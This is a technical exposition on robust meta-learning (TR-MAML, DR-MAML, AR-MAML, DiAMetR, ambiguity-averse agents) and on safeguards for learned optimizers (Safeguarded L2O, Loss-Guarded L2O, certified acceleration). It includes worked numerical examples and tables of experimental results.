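Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replaced the average by the worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_\tau \; \ell_\tau(\theta)$$

They applied this objective to MAML to get TR-MAML, proved that its training converges, and bounded its error on new tasks. In their experiments, TR-MAML outperformed MAML on the worst task and under shifts in the task distribution.

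The drawback is that a single freak task can dictate the whole training. Wang and colleagues consider such solutions too conservative and propose a compromise, which is to minimise the mean loss over the worst fraction of tasks. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. Its parameter α sets the fraction, so α = 0.8 means the worst fifth. Suppose three learners have the following losses on ten equally likely tasks:

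| Learner | Losses | Mean | Mean of worst fifth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| B | 6 on nine tasks, 8 on one | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8 |
| C | 7.5 on every task | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A is best on average, B is best on the worst fifth of tasks, and C is best in the worst case. The worst-fifth measure is an example of CVaR, which equals the average over all tasks when α = 0 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 1.

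An equivalent formula avoids having to sort the tasks:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_\xi \left( \xi + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\max(\ell_\tau(\theta) - \xi,\; 0)\right] \right)$$

Here ξ is a threshold, and only losses above it count. For learner A and α = 0.8, the losses on two of the ten tasks exceed a threshold of 8, by 1 and 2. The average excess over all ten tasks is 0.3. Dividing by 0.2 gives 1.5, and adding the threshold gives 9.5. A threshold of 7 would give 10, which is why the formula takes the minimum.

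CVaR is also the highest average loss that an adversary could cause by making each task at most 1/(1 − α) times as common. With α = 0.8 that factor is five, so an adversary facing learner A would put half the probability on the task with loss 9 and half on the task with loss 10, which again gives 9.5. A low CVaR therefore guarantees good average performance under every such shift in the task distribution, and training for this guarantee is called distributionally robust meta-training. But the guarantee doesn't cover tasks that the training distribution never produces, because their probability is zero and remains zero when multiplied by five.

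### Practising on the hardest tasks

Computing CVaR exactly would require the loss on every possible task, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the batch of tasks at each training step. The algorithm first adapts the learner to each task in the batch, measures the loss on that task's query set, and estimates the threshold ξ from these losses. It then updates the learner using only the tasks whose losses are above the threshold. With a batch of five tasks and α = 0.4, for example, only the three tasks with the highest losses affect the update.

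Applying this to MAML gives DR-MAML. Wang and colleagues prove that training finds at least a local optimum if the loss changes smoothly enough and the estimated threshold is close to the true one. Those conditions are hard to check for a real network, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

The first experiment used sine waves, with many easy tasks and several difficult ones in training and the full range of tasks in the test. With ten support points, the average squared error was 0.66 for MAML, 0.77 for TR-MAML and 0.54 for DR-MAML. TR-MAML and DR-MAML were nearly equal on the single worst task (1.68 and 1.70), but DR-MAML was clearly better over the worst 30% of tasks (0.96 against 1.27). With five support points, TR-MAML did better on the worst task (2.28 against 2.91), and the two were about equal over the worst 30%.

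The method that ignores the easy tasks still has the lowest average error. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shift between training and test. The test contains a larger share of difficult tasks than the training does, so a learner that gives them extra weight in training is better matched to it. The advantage would probably be smaller on a test with the same mix as the training.

They also trained the three methods to classify photographs from miniImageNet, with five classes per task and one labelled image per class. The table gives accuracies in percent on the eight training tasks and four unseen ones.

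| Method | Training tasks, average | Training tasks, worst | Unseen tasks, average | Unseen tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 70.1 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 44.7 |
| TR-MAML | 63.2 | 60.7 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| DR-MAML | 70.2 | 63.4 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

On the training tasks, TR-MAML's accuracy was nearly 13 points higher than MAML's on the worst task but 7 points lower on average. It was also slightly lower over the worst half of the tasks, at 62.1% against 63.2%. DR-MAML raised accuracy on the worst task by 15 points without lowering the average.

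DR-MAML helped much less on unseen tasks. It improved the worst one by 2.4 points, about a sixth of its gain on the worst training task, and did not lower the average.

The pattern is the same on Omniglot's handwritten characters, with twenty classes per task, but a different method does best. Worst-task accuracy rose from 33.9% with MAML to 82.4% with TR-MAML on the training alphabets, and from 49.7% to 58.4% on new alphabets. DR-MAML reached only 51.0% on the worst task from the new alphabets, although its average of 74.6% was about the same as TR-MAML's.

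It is hard to tell how much accuracy TR-MAML loses on the training alphabets in exchange for that robustness, because the reported figures are inconsistent. The averages are 99.2% for MAML and 92.2% for TR-MAML, which would be a loss of 7 points. But MAML's mean on its worst half of tasks is 80.9%, so its plain average could be at most about 90.5%, even with perfect accuracy on the other half. Either the two measures weight the tasks differently or one of the numbers is wrong.

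A designer also has to choose α. On sine waves, DR-MAML had a lower average error than either alternative for most values up to 0.8, but above 0.8 its average error approached TR-MAML's. Batch size also matters, because a threshold estimated from a few tasks is very noisy. Larger batches reduced the average error on sine waves up to a point and then raised it, and Wang and colleagues describe choosing the batch size as an open difficulty.

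### An adversary that generates tasks

DR-MAML has to wait for hard tasks to turn up in a batch. In later work, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, train a second network to generate them. Two numbers define each task, such as the amplitude and phase of a sine wave. The generator takes tasks from the original distribution $p_0$ and transforms them into a new distribution $p_\phi$, which it adjusts to make the learner's loss as high as possible. The learner adjusts θ to lower the loss on the same tasks:

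$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\phi}\left[\ell_\tau(\theta)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\phi) \le \delta$$

After each update of the learner, the generator network samples some tasks and raises the probability of those on which the learner's loss is above average. The method is called AR-MAML when the learner is MAML.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and δ caps it. Without a cap, the generator could end up producing only a single very hard task. With the arguments in this order, the divergence is large when ordinary tasks become rare, so the cap ensures that the generator still produces them.

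The cap limits how much probability can move to strange tasks, but not how strange those tasks can be. Suppose half the probability stays on ordinary tasks and half moves to tasks that never occurred before. The divergence is then ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the new tasks are waves of a slightly higher amplitude or something else entirely. How strange the tasks can be depends on what the generator can produce, and a generator that can change only the amplitude and phase will never produce a straight line.

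The experiments covered sine waves, simulated single and double pendulums, and two robot navigation problems. Each entry in the table below is a mean squared error on sine waves whose original distribution is uniform, using five support points. "Worst half" is the CVaR with α = 0.5.

| Method | Original tasks, average | Original tasks, worst half | Generated tasks, average | Generated tasks, worst half |
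|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.508 | 0.883 |
| TR-MAML | 0.539 | 0.868 | 0.548 | 0.879 |
| DR-MAML | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.836 |
| AR-MAML | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.405 | 0.671 |

AR-MAML's biggest lead is on the generated tasks, which come from the final distribution of its own adversary, so only AR-MAML had trained on very similar tasks. It even made smaller errors on them than on the original tasks, which is strange for tasks meant to be difficult. MAML's average error was only 2% higher on the generated tasks than on the original ones, so they weren't very difficult for an ordinary learner either. The original tasks give a fairer comparison. On those, AR-MAML's average error was about 4% below DR-MAML's, and the difference over the worst half is within the margin of error.

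The other tests in the same table look similar. Wang and colleagues ran six comparisons, using a uniform and a normal original distribution for the waves and for each pendulum system. AR-MAML had the lowest errors on the generated tasks in all six. DR-MAML had lower errors than AR-MAML on the worst half of the original tasks in two comparisons, and in one of those, a pendulum test, it also had a lower average error on the original tasks (0.574 against 0.586).

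In these small problems, AR-MAML and DR-MAML did no worse than MAML on ordinary tasks. TR-MAML's average error on the original waves was 8% higher than MAML's, and its error over the worst half was no lower. As of August 2025, when the AR-MAML paper appeared at the KDD conference, the large improvements were still on shifts that resemble the ones in training.

Robustness to hard tasks also doesn't imply robustness to noise. When Wang and colleagues added small random errors to the support labels of sine waves, AR-MAML and DR-MAML both performed much worse on the original distribution, although they still outperformed the other methods.

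Designers can also use the generator's distribution to see which tasks are hard. For sine waves, it concentrated on amplitudes between 3 and 5 and phases between 0 and 1. It would favor large amplitudes in any case, because the same relative error produces a larger squared error. For the single pendulum, it avoided long heavy pendulums and short light ones, which were easier to predict. Wang and colleagues caution that the generator may concentrate on some hard combinations and miss others.

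### Searching for a hidden goal

Robust training is also used in reinforcement learning. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020) measure each task by its sub-optimality gap, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns after adapting. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment on one task, searches the task family for the task where that model leads to the largest gap, and repeats. They report better worst-case performance and better results on OOD tasks than earlier methods.

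The designer must still decide how wide a range of tasks to prepare for, and a range that is too wide or too narrow hurts performance. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) analyse this trade-off in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple search problem. Each task has a goal in a hidden location, and the agent makes repeated attempts until it finds the goal. They prove that the agent should visit each location with a frequency proportional to the square root of the probability that the goal is there.

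Suppose there are 100 places, and the goal was always in the same ten of them during training. An agent that prepares for foreign goals 10% of the time assigns a probability of 0.09 to each familiar place and about 0.0011 to each foreign one. The square roots are 0.3 and 0.033, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives visiting frequencies of 5% and 0.56%. On average, this agent needs 20 attempts for a familiar goal and 180 for a foreign one. The same calculation for other levels of preparation gives these numbers:

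| Share of foreign goals the agent prepares for | Attempts for a familiar goal | Attempts for a foreign goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | never finds it |
| 10% | 20 | 180 |
| 50% | 40 | 120 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |

Even a little preparation helps a great deal with unfamiliar goals, but it doubles the time needed to reach familiar ones. Full preparation amounts to ignoring the training distribution, and familiar goals then take ten times as long as with no preparation. In this case, the robust agent is slower in familiar surroundings because it searches more widely, not because it is more timid.

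Ajay and colleagues avoid choosing one level by training a population of policies, each for a different degree of shift. Their method, DiAMetR, selects one of them after deployment. Training the policies requires shifted tasks, and DiAMetR uses a generative model to create those outside the range of the training set. An encoder compresses the agent's experience on a training task into a vector z, and a decoder turns z into a description of what distinguishes that task, such as its reward function.

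Across the training tasks, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A shifted task distribution is another normal distribution over z, and the degree of shift is the KL divergence between the two. Doubling the standard deviation of z in one dimension, for example, gives a divergence of 0.32, and tripling it gives 0.65. For each limit on this divergence, DiAMetR trains a policy against an adversary that looks for the worst distribution within the limit. The first policy, with a limit of zero, is an ordinary meta-learned policy.

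At deployment, DiAMetR treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem. It tries the policies on the new tasks and increasingly favours those that earn the most reward. Selection takes 250 rounds, each of one or two episodes for the robots tested. After that, the chosen policy can adapt to each further task within a single round.

The main tests used four simulated robot problems. In one, a four-legged robot had to find a hidden target, which was within a distance of 0.5 during training and up to 0.7 away in the test. In another, a robot had to push a block to a target up to twice as far away as any in training. DiAMetR matched or outperformed three standard meta-learning methods (RL², VariBAD and HyperX) on all the shifts, even though Ajay and colleagues let those methods fine-tune on the same 250 rounds. It also did at least as well on the original tasks. Its performance fell as the shift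 grew, but much more slowly than theirs.

Robust training can also make adapting to a shifted task much faster than learning it from scratch. On a simpler navigation problem, soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, needed more than a million time steps to solve the shifted tasks. Pretraining it on the original tasks did not bring this below a million. DiAMetR chose its policy in 30,000 steps and could then solve each new task in about 60. If that ratio held more generally, falling back to a generic learner on a moderately shifted task would often waste many time steps.

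### Beyond the widest set

The obvious objection to all of these methods is that they protect only against the chosen set of shifts. DR-MAML can only make existing tasks more common, AR-MAML can only use the parameters its generator controls, and a robot prepared for targets within a certain radius has no guarantee beyond it.

A defender of robust training can reply that DiAMetR chooses the set after deployment, on the basis of the actual tasks. This is a good answer to a designer who can't tell how large a shift to expect. Ajay and colleagues compared the adaptive choice with a fixed medium set and a fixed large one. The large set did worse when the shift was small, and the adaptive choice was better overall. (The exception was a version of the four-legged robot problem in which the reward changes smoothly with distance to the target. There a medium set did as well as the adaptive choice.)

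However, DiAMetR can only choose among sets fixed before deployment. The widest set contains whatever the generator can express, which depends heavily on what its designers already knew. The decoder is built on the assumption that every task has one rewarded location when rewards vary, and that tasks differ by a constant push, such as wind, when the dynamics vary. A plain generative model without this structure performed worse on the shifted tasks. Every test also stayed within these assumptions, with targets further away or winds stronger than in training. None used a moving target or a reward for avoiding a place, so the tests show extrapolation only in directions the designers had anticipated.

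Knowing the size of the shift isn't enough to choose the right set either. In another experiment, Ajay and colleagues trained each policy on a narrow ring of targets around the training region, instead of on a full disc that includes it. When the test targets also lay on rings, this variant succeeded almost every time and beat the standard version. When they lay on discs, it did no better than ordinary RL². The researchers conclude that the best choice depends on the form of the shift, which a designer doesn't know in advance.

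The selection also takes time and needs rewards. Ajay and colleagues assume that the shift is unknown but stays fixed, so the policy chosen over the 250 rounds can be used on many later tasks. For an odd task that arrives only once, the choice would come too late. A few-shot classifier that gets five labelled images and no further feedback couldn't choose this way at all. Some of the 250 rounds also use policies that work badly on the new tasks, which is harmless in a simulator but could damage a real robot.

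Choosing the set after deployment is also a form of detection. If the policy for large shifts earns the most reward, the tasks have probably shifted a lot. This information comes from the rewards of acting, so it avoids the problem of likelihoods that rank tasks backwards. But the bandit only compares policies with each other, so if all of them fail, it will settle on the least bad one without raising an alarm. A designer could add a minimum acceptable reward to catch that case.

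DiAMetR's adaptive choice therefore protects a wider range of tasks and removes the need to guess one distance in advance. This kind of training still gives no protection for tasks outside that range.

### A marble of an unknown colour

Another proposal is to teach the learner what to do when it recognises that it lacks knowledge. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, as with a roulette wheel, and ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown. Standard meta-training produces agents that ignore this difference. They maximise expected reward under their learned prior, and in a new situation they act as if the prior still supplied the right probabilities.

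Suppose an agent has to draw a marble from one of two boxes. Every marble in the left box is worth 0. The right box contains only blue marbles, and the agent has no idea what they are worth. If its prior gives equal probability to −1, 0 and +1, then both boxes have an expected value of 0 and it is indifferent. An ambiguity-averse agent instead considers a set Δ of possible priors and values each action a by the worst of them:

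$$Q(a) = \min_{p \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_p\left[\text{reward} \mid a\right]$$

If one of those priors assigns blue marbles a value of −1, the right box is worth −1 and the agent takes the left one.

This is the same worst-case objective, applied to the agent's own beliefs at the moment of decision. As the agent sees what blue marbles are worth, the priors in Δ move closer together, so its caution disappears once it is no longer needed. By contrast, a policy trained for a fixed degree of shift keeps giving up some performance for robustness for as long as it is in use.

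Grau-Moya and colleagues built such an agent from an ensemble of 20 networks, each trained separately on boxes with red, white and green marbles, worth −1, 0 and +1. The networks learn similar values for familiar boxes because training pushes them all towards the same best solution. Training doesn't determine their values for an unfamiliar colour, so they tend to disagree there.

Another network, the top-level policy, chooses the action. Its only information about the boxes is the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's values for each action. The top-level policy trained on boxes that also contained blue marbles, which were new to the ensemble. In one version the blue marbles reduced the agent's reward, and in another they increased it.

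The test replaced blue with yellow, a colour that neither the ensemble nor the top-level policy had seen. The more yellow marbles a box contained, the more the ensemble's values varied. Agents that had lost reward on blue marbles tended to avoid yellow ones, while agents that had gained from blue marbles sought out the yellow ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues report similar behaviour in a simple grid world, where the agent moves around and chooses which marbles to pick up.

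The yellow marble lies outside every training distribution, so this result goes further than anything in DR-MAML, AR-MAML or DiAMetR. The agent has learned from a single unfamiliar colour how to respond to unfamiliar things in general, though it doesn't know what yellow marbles are worth.

That attitude depends on the examples the agent learned from. An agent that has learned from harmful blue marbles will also avoid valuable yellow ones, and one that has learned from valuable blue marbles will choose harmful yellow ones. In a dangerous environment, avoiding something valuable is usually the less harmful mistake, so a designer would probably choose the cautious agent. Caution works only where there is a safe alternative, such as the box of white marbles. A medical classifier that has to return one of five diagnoses has no safe alternative unless its designer adds an option to abstain.

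The method also does not reduce the need for detection, because it relies on disagreement within the ensemble as a detector. If all 20 networks happen to agree on a wrong value, the agent will be confident and wrong. Robust training replaces the threshold and the hand-written response, since the top-level policy learns from experience how much disagreement to tolerate and what to do about it.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also discuss a default policy, a fixed response such as stopping that the agent uses when there is too much ambiguity and that doesn't depend on the ensemble's values. To learn a default that suits the situation, the top-level policy needs the raw observations as well as the ensemble's summary. They warn that it could then learn to ignore the ensemble, since the observations already contain enough information for the training tasks. The problem would only show up when the agent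 met something new, where a policy that ignored the ensemble's disagreement would be useless. They leave this problem to future work.

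## The view that a generic learner should run alongside

A generic learner, such as gradient descent, can run alongside the learned method, while a guard compares their results and selects which to keep. This approach doesn't require judging whether a task is familiar. Detection depends on that judgment, which can be wrong when a likelihood score rates unfamiliar tasks as more likely than familiar ones. Robust training requires the designer to anticipate future tasks, and it can fail when a shift falls outside the range they prepared for.

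The case for this is strongest for learned optimizers, because their task is to lower a loss that the system can measure at any time. A bad update shows up directly in that loss. A learned optimizer can also fail on a familiar task because the run lasts longer than its training runs did. A detector that checks only the data and the network would miss this failure, but comparing the optimizer's results with the generic learner's can catch it. If an unfamiliar task does no harm, the guard keeps using the learned updates, so there is no false alarm.

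### A residual that has to shrink

In *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a guard for systems that solve many similar convex problems, such as reconstructing one signal after another from noisy measurements. (In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one.) They call the method Safeguarded L2O, where L2O stands for "learning to optimize".

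Its generic learner is an operator T, which carries out one step of a standard algorithm. For gradient descent with step size λ, this is

$$T(x) = x - \lambda \nabla f(x)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero and T leaves x where it is, so the minimum is a fixed point of T. The distance ‖x − T(x)‖, called the fixed-point residual, therefore shows how far x still is from solving the problem, even though nobody knows the solution. At each step the learned optimizer proposes a point $y_k$, and the guard checks the residual there:

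$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} y_k & \text{if } \|y_k - T(y_k)\| \le \alpha \mu_k \\ T(x_k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\mu_k$ initially equals the residual at the starting point, and α is a constant just below 1. The second line is the fallback, an ordinary step of the standard algorithm from the old point.

Take f(x) = x², starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The gradient is 2x, so T(x) = 0.8x and the residual is 0.2|x|. The threshold starts at 0.2, and with α = 0.99 a proposal passes if its residual is at most 0.198. A proposal of 0.3 has a residual of 0.06 and passes. A proposal of −2 has a residual of 0.4, so the guard discards it and takes the gradient step to 0.8 instead.

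The threshold falls as the run makes progress, and Heaton and colleagues give five rules for lowering it. One sets it to the most recent residual that passed the test. Another multiplies it by a constant, such as 0.9, after each pass. Suppose the learned optimizer has reached 0.3, where the residual is 0.06, and now proposes 0.5, where the residual is a worse 0.1. The first rule has set the threshold to 0.06, so the proposal fails. Under the second rule the threshold is still 0.18, so the proposal passes.

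The guard lets some worse points through because a learned optimizer can get worse for a few steps and still finish ahead. If the threshold follows the residual too closely, the guard removes much of what the optimizer learned. If it follows too loosely, the run can oscillate and converge slowly. Heaton and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold rule by trying several on a separate set of problems.

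They prove that the guarded run approaches the set of solutions, however bad the learned optimizer is. The proof assumes that the fixed points of T are exactly the solutions, that T is an averaged operator (a weighted average of the identity map and a map that never moves two points further apart), and that the residual grows without limit far from the origin. It also requires the threshold to go to zero if proposals keep passing, which all five rules ensure. If only finitely many proposals pass, the run eventually uses only the standard algorithm, which converges. If infinitely many pass, the shrinking threshold forces the residual to zero.

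The guard rarely used the fallback in the experiments. One task was to recover a list of 500 numbers, most of them zero, from 250 noisy measurements. About 10% of the numbers were non-zero in training, compared with about 20% in the shifted test, where the values were also more spread out. On the shifted problems, the learned optimizer diverged when it ran alone but converged with the guard, which used the fallback only at steps 2, 7 and 12. Another optimizer, trained to remove Gaussian noise from photographs, was tested on an image with black and white specks. There, the guard used the fallback intermittently from the third step on.

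In a fourth experiment, on least-squares problems with non-negative solutions, the test solutions came from a distribution with a much higher mean than in training. The learned updates still worked about as well as before, and the guard never activated. A good detector of tasks outside the training distribution would have flagged these problems for no benefit.

### Comparing the two losses

*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) proposed a more direct test called Loss-Guarded L2O. The learned optimizer and the generic one each propose a new point from the same starting point, and the guard keeps the point with the lower loss.

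In the example above, gradient descent moves from 1 to 0.8, where the loss is 0.64. Loss-Guarded L2O accepts a learned proposal only if its loss is lower than the loss gradient descent would reach from the current point. It therefore accepts a proposal of 0.3, which has a loss of 0.09, and rejects a proposal of −2, which has a loss of 4. It also rejects a proposal of 0.9, which has a loss of 0.81. Safeguarded L2O would accept 0.9 because it only requires progress relative to earlier points, and the residual of 0.18 is low enough to pass.

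But comparing single steps can be too greedy. For example, a learned optimizer might have learned to minimize functions like f(x, y) = ½(x² + 10y²) by taking one gradient step of size 1 and then one of size 0.1. From (1, 1), where the loss is 5.5, the first step leads to (0, −9) and a loss of 405, and the second lands exactly on the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent with step size 0.1 goes to (0.9, 0), where the loss is 0.405, and then needs dozens of steps to bring x close to zero. Either guard would reject the learned optimizer's first step and so never reach the second. If the loss guard compared losses only after two steps, it would choose the learned optimizer.

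Vítků and colleagues met the same problem in practice. Their learned optimizer begins by exploring, and the loss rises considerably before it falls. They therefore let each optimizer take ten steps on the same ten mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training data. The guard then compares each optimizer's average loss over ten other mini-batches.

### What the convergence theorem covers

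Vítků and colleagues prove that the guarded sequence converges to the global minimum if the loss f is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex and gradient descent uses a constant step size λ below 2/L. Smoothness means that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least μ.

The argument takes two steps. Smoothness guarantees that a gradient step lowers the loss by a certain amount:

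$$f(x - \lambda \nabla f(x)) \le f(x) - \lambda\left(1 - \tfrac{\lambda L}{2}\right)\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

The guard accepts a learned proposal only if its loss is lower still, so the inequality holds whichever optimizer wins. Strong convexity then ensures that the gradient is large wherever the loss is well above its minimum f*, because $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge 2\mu(f(x) - f^*)$. Together these give

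$$f(x_{k+1}) - f^* \le \left(1 - 2\mu\lambda\left(1 - \tfrac{\lambda L}{2}\right)\right)\left(f(x_k) - f^*\right)$$

For f(x) = x², both L and μ equal 2, and a step size of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.64. After ten steps from x = 1, the loss is at most 0.012, even if a malfunctioning optimizer proposes random numbers. (The published theorem also requires λ to be below 2μ, which this derivation does not need.)

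A second version of the theorem covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a mini-batch. This version assumes that the estimate is right on average and has limited variance, and that the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary neural networks because their losses aren't convex. Vítků and colleagues say that the sequence then converges to a local minimum instead of the global one, but their proofs cover only the strongly convex case. The first inequality above does not need convexity, so if the guard could measure the loss exactly, the gradient would still have to shrink to zero on any smooth loss that has a lower bound. But the gradient is also zero at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, and at a poor local minimum.

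The theorem also compares single updates from the same point, not whole runs. On a loss with many local minima, the guard may accept a proposal that gives a lower loss now but leads to a poor minimum that gradient descent alone would have avoided. The loss is also measured on the training data, so the guard would not detect that the network had begun to memorise its examples.

### From a small network to TinyImageNet

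For this reason, the experiments matter more than the theorem. Vítků and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to act as an optimizer. It practiced in runs of 100 steps, training a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They then applied it to longer runs, other data and convolutional networks, which process images with small filters that slide across them. The fallback was SGD without momentum, and they ran each experiment five times.

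| Data and network | Learned optimizer alone | Safeguarded L2O | Loss-Guarded L2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | fast, diverges after about 1,000 steps | stable but slower at the start | fast, then switches to SGD |
| Circles, small network | fast, diverges later | stable but slower at the start | fast, unstable after 20,000 steps |
| Spirals, small network | escapes where SGD gets stuck | escapes, but more slowly | escapes and ends well ahead of both parts |
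| MNIST, convolutional | diverges quickly | diverges | follows SGD |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | diverges quickly | diverges | uses SGD from the start |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional | diverges | diverges at once | nearly identical to SGD |

The learned optimizer failed even on the familiar task, in the first row, once the run was long enough. On the convolutional networks it was useless from the start, but the guard nearly eliminated the damage. Spirals is a set of points on a plane that are hard for a small network to separate. After 50,000 steps of switching between SGD and the learned optimizer, the guarded run on Spirals had a much lower loss than either alone.

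The comparison with Safeguarded L2O is not entirely fair, because Heaton and colleagues designed it for convex problems, where a small residual means the solution is near. A neural network can have a small gradient where its loss is high, so a bad proposal may pass the test. This is one possible reason for the failures on convolutional networks. Vítků and colleagues searched for better settings in the first of these experiments but found none.

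A guarded run also has the weaknesses of its fallback. Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts its step sizes, often did better in the long run than Loss-Guarded L2O with plain SGD as its fallback. Using Adam as the fallback improved the results on Spirals considerably, although the theorem applies only if the fallback has its own convergence guarantee. Adam also keeps running averages of past gradients, which go out of date while another optimizer makes the updates. *AOS* (2026), which switches between three existing optimizers, handles a similar problem by carrying the averages over at each switch. If the learning rates of the two optimizers differ widely, it also changes the rate gradually over 400 steps to prevent a jump in the loss.

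Frequent fallback shows that the learned updates have stopped helping, but it doesn't show why. On CIFAR-10, the guard used SGD from the start, which a user could take as a warning. On MNIST, it also ended up using SGD, even though the data and network were both familiar.

### Ten mini-batches are not enough

The instability on Circles, another simple set of points, is the most important failure in these experiments because the guard causes it, rather than the learned optimizer. Vítků and colleagues suspected that the loss estimate was to blame. Late in a run, the two proposals have nearly equal losses, and an average over ten mini-batches is too noisy to tell which is lower.

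Suppose SGD's point is better by 0.001, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.01. The guard then picks the wrong point 46% of the time. With 2,000 mini-batches instead of ten, the standard error would fall to 0.0007, and the guard would pick the wrong point 8% of the time. Letting the optimizers run for longer before each comparison also helps, because it gives the gap between their losses more time to grow.

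Vítků and colleagues tested this explanation after the paper came out. They reran three of the unstable experiments with 2,000 or 5,000 steps before each comparison and 2,000 mini-batches for measuring the loss. The instability disappeared, which is good evidence for the explanation. But they did not rerun the worst case, in which a second learned optimizer, trained on a convolutional network and CIFAR-10, had to train a convolutional network on MNIST. After about 100,000 steps, the guard was switching rapidly between this optimizer and the generic one, and the loss rose significantly.

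The drawback of long blocks is that the guard can change its decision only once every few thousand steps. Vítků and colleagues suggest starting with short blocks and lengthening them when the two losses become hard to tell apart.

Another remedy is to make the guard stricter. When the two proposals are equally good, the loss guard picks the learned one about half the time. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which concerns decision systems that use language models, accepts a new candidate only if it passes a sign test on held-out data, which compares the candidate's number of wins with what tosses of a fair coin would give. A loss guard with ten mini-batches could require the learned optimizer to win on at least nine, which happens by luck in only about 1% of cases. A run of 100,000 steps in blocks of ten would involve 10,000 comparisons, so about a hundred proposals could still pass by luck, but the fallback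 would be used most of the time.

### Guarantees without a comparison

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 builds the protection into the learned optimizer instead of checking its proposals one by one. Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, point out that a proof of eventual convergence, like the one for Safeguarded L2O, generally gives no bound after a fixed number of steps. A controller that has to answer within milliseconds needs such a bound.

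Their optimizer learns only a few numbers per step, such as the step size and the momentum. These numbers are the same for every problem, so another program can compute the largest possible error after, say, 30 steps on any convex function of a given smoothness. Training adds a penalty whenever this worst case exceeds a target. Because the certificate covers the whole sequence of steps, a single step may raise the loss if later steps make up for it, as in the two-step example above.

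Sambharya and colleagues tested this on a signal-recovery problem much like the one Heaton and colleagues used. For familiar problems, the table gives the average number of steps needed to come within 0.01 and 0.0001 of the lowest possible loss.

| Method | Within 0.01 | Within 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method (standard, not learned) | 27 | 60 |
| Learned step sizes | 26 | 36 |
| Learned step sizes with a guard | 25 | 50 |
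| Learned step sizes and momentum | 18 | 22 |
| Learned step sizes and momentum, certified | 20 | 29 |

The guard kept all of the gains from learning at low accuracy, but lost more than half of them at high accuracy. The certificate added seven steps. When Sambharya and colleagues tripled the variance of the signals, both optimizers with neither a certificate nor a guard diverged, ending with errors at least eight orders of magnitude larger than at the start. After 30 steps, the certified optimizer's error was one-sixth that of Nesterov's method.

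Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, describe safeguards like Heaton and colleagues' as "possibly conservative" and allow the learned part more freedom. They start from a standard algorithm whose error shrinks by at least a constant factor γ at every step, and add a learned correction $v_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = T(x_t) + v_t$$

The network can output any correction whose size falls at the same exponential rate as the error. Martin and colleagues prove that the combined algorithm then keeps that rate, up to a polynomial factor, and, conversely, that every algorithm with that rate can take this form, except for odd ones that keep jumping between solutions. The results extend to some non-convex functions on which gradient descent is known to converge quickly.

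This guarantee allows much more damage early on than a loss guard does, because nothing rejects a bad correction when it arrives, and its effect only fades over time. For f(x) = x² with step size 0.1, the factor γ is 0.8. Suppose a broken network always adds the correction $0.8^t$. Starting from x = 1, the run is at 1.45 after ten steps, further from the minimum than at the start, while a loss guard would have kept it within 0.11 of the minimum. After 50 steps, the run is within 0.001 of the minimum.

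For functions like these, a designer can prove things in advance that nobody can prove about a typical neural network. Martin and colleagues do cite an earlier method for smooth non-convex problems, but it guarantees convergence only to points where the gradient is zero. It still trained neural networks better than a finely tuned Adam.

Other kinds of solver also use guards that check individual proposals. *Repairability of Inexact Solvers in Recursive State Estimation with Machine Learning* (2026) applies a limited learned correction to an approximate solution, accepts the result if its residual is small enough, and otherwise runs a verified method. In *CASP* (2026), a learned model removes the parts of a large optimization problem that it predicts are irrelevant. A classical approximation algorithm takes over if no valid solution remains or the solver runs out of time.

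### Value estimates as an extra input

In reinforcement learning, the generic learner can also supply information to the learned one instead of competing with it. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm inside RL², the meta-learned agent that adapts through its memory.

This algorithm starts from scratch on each new task. It records where each action led and what reward it brought, builds a simple model of the environment, and uses that model to estimate the value Q(s, a) of every action a in the current situation s. This value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. The meta-learned network receives these estimates along with its usual history and a count of how often the agent has tried each action.

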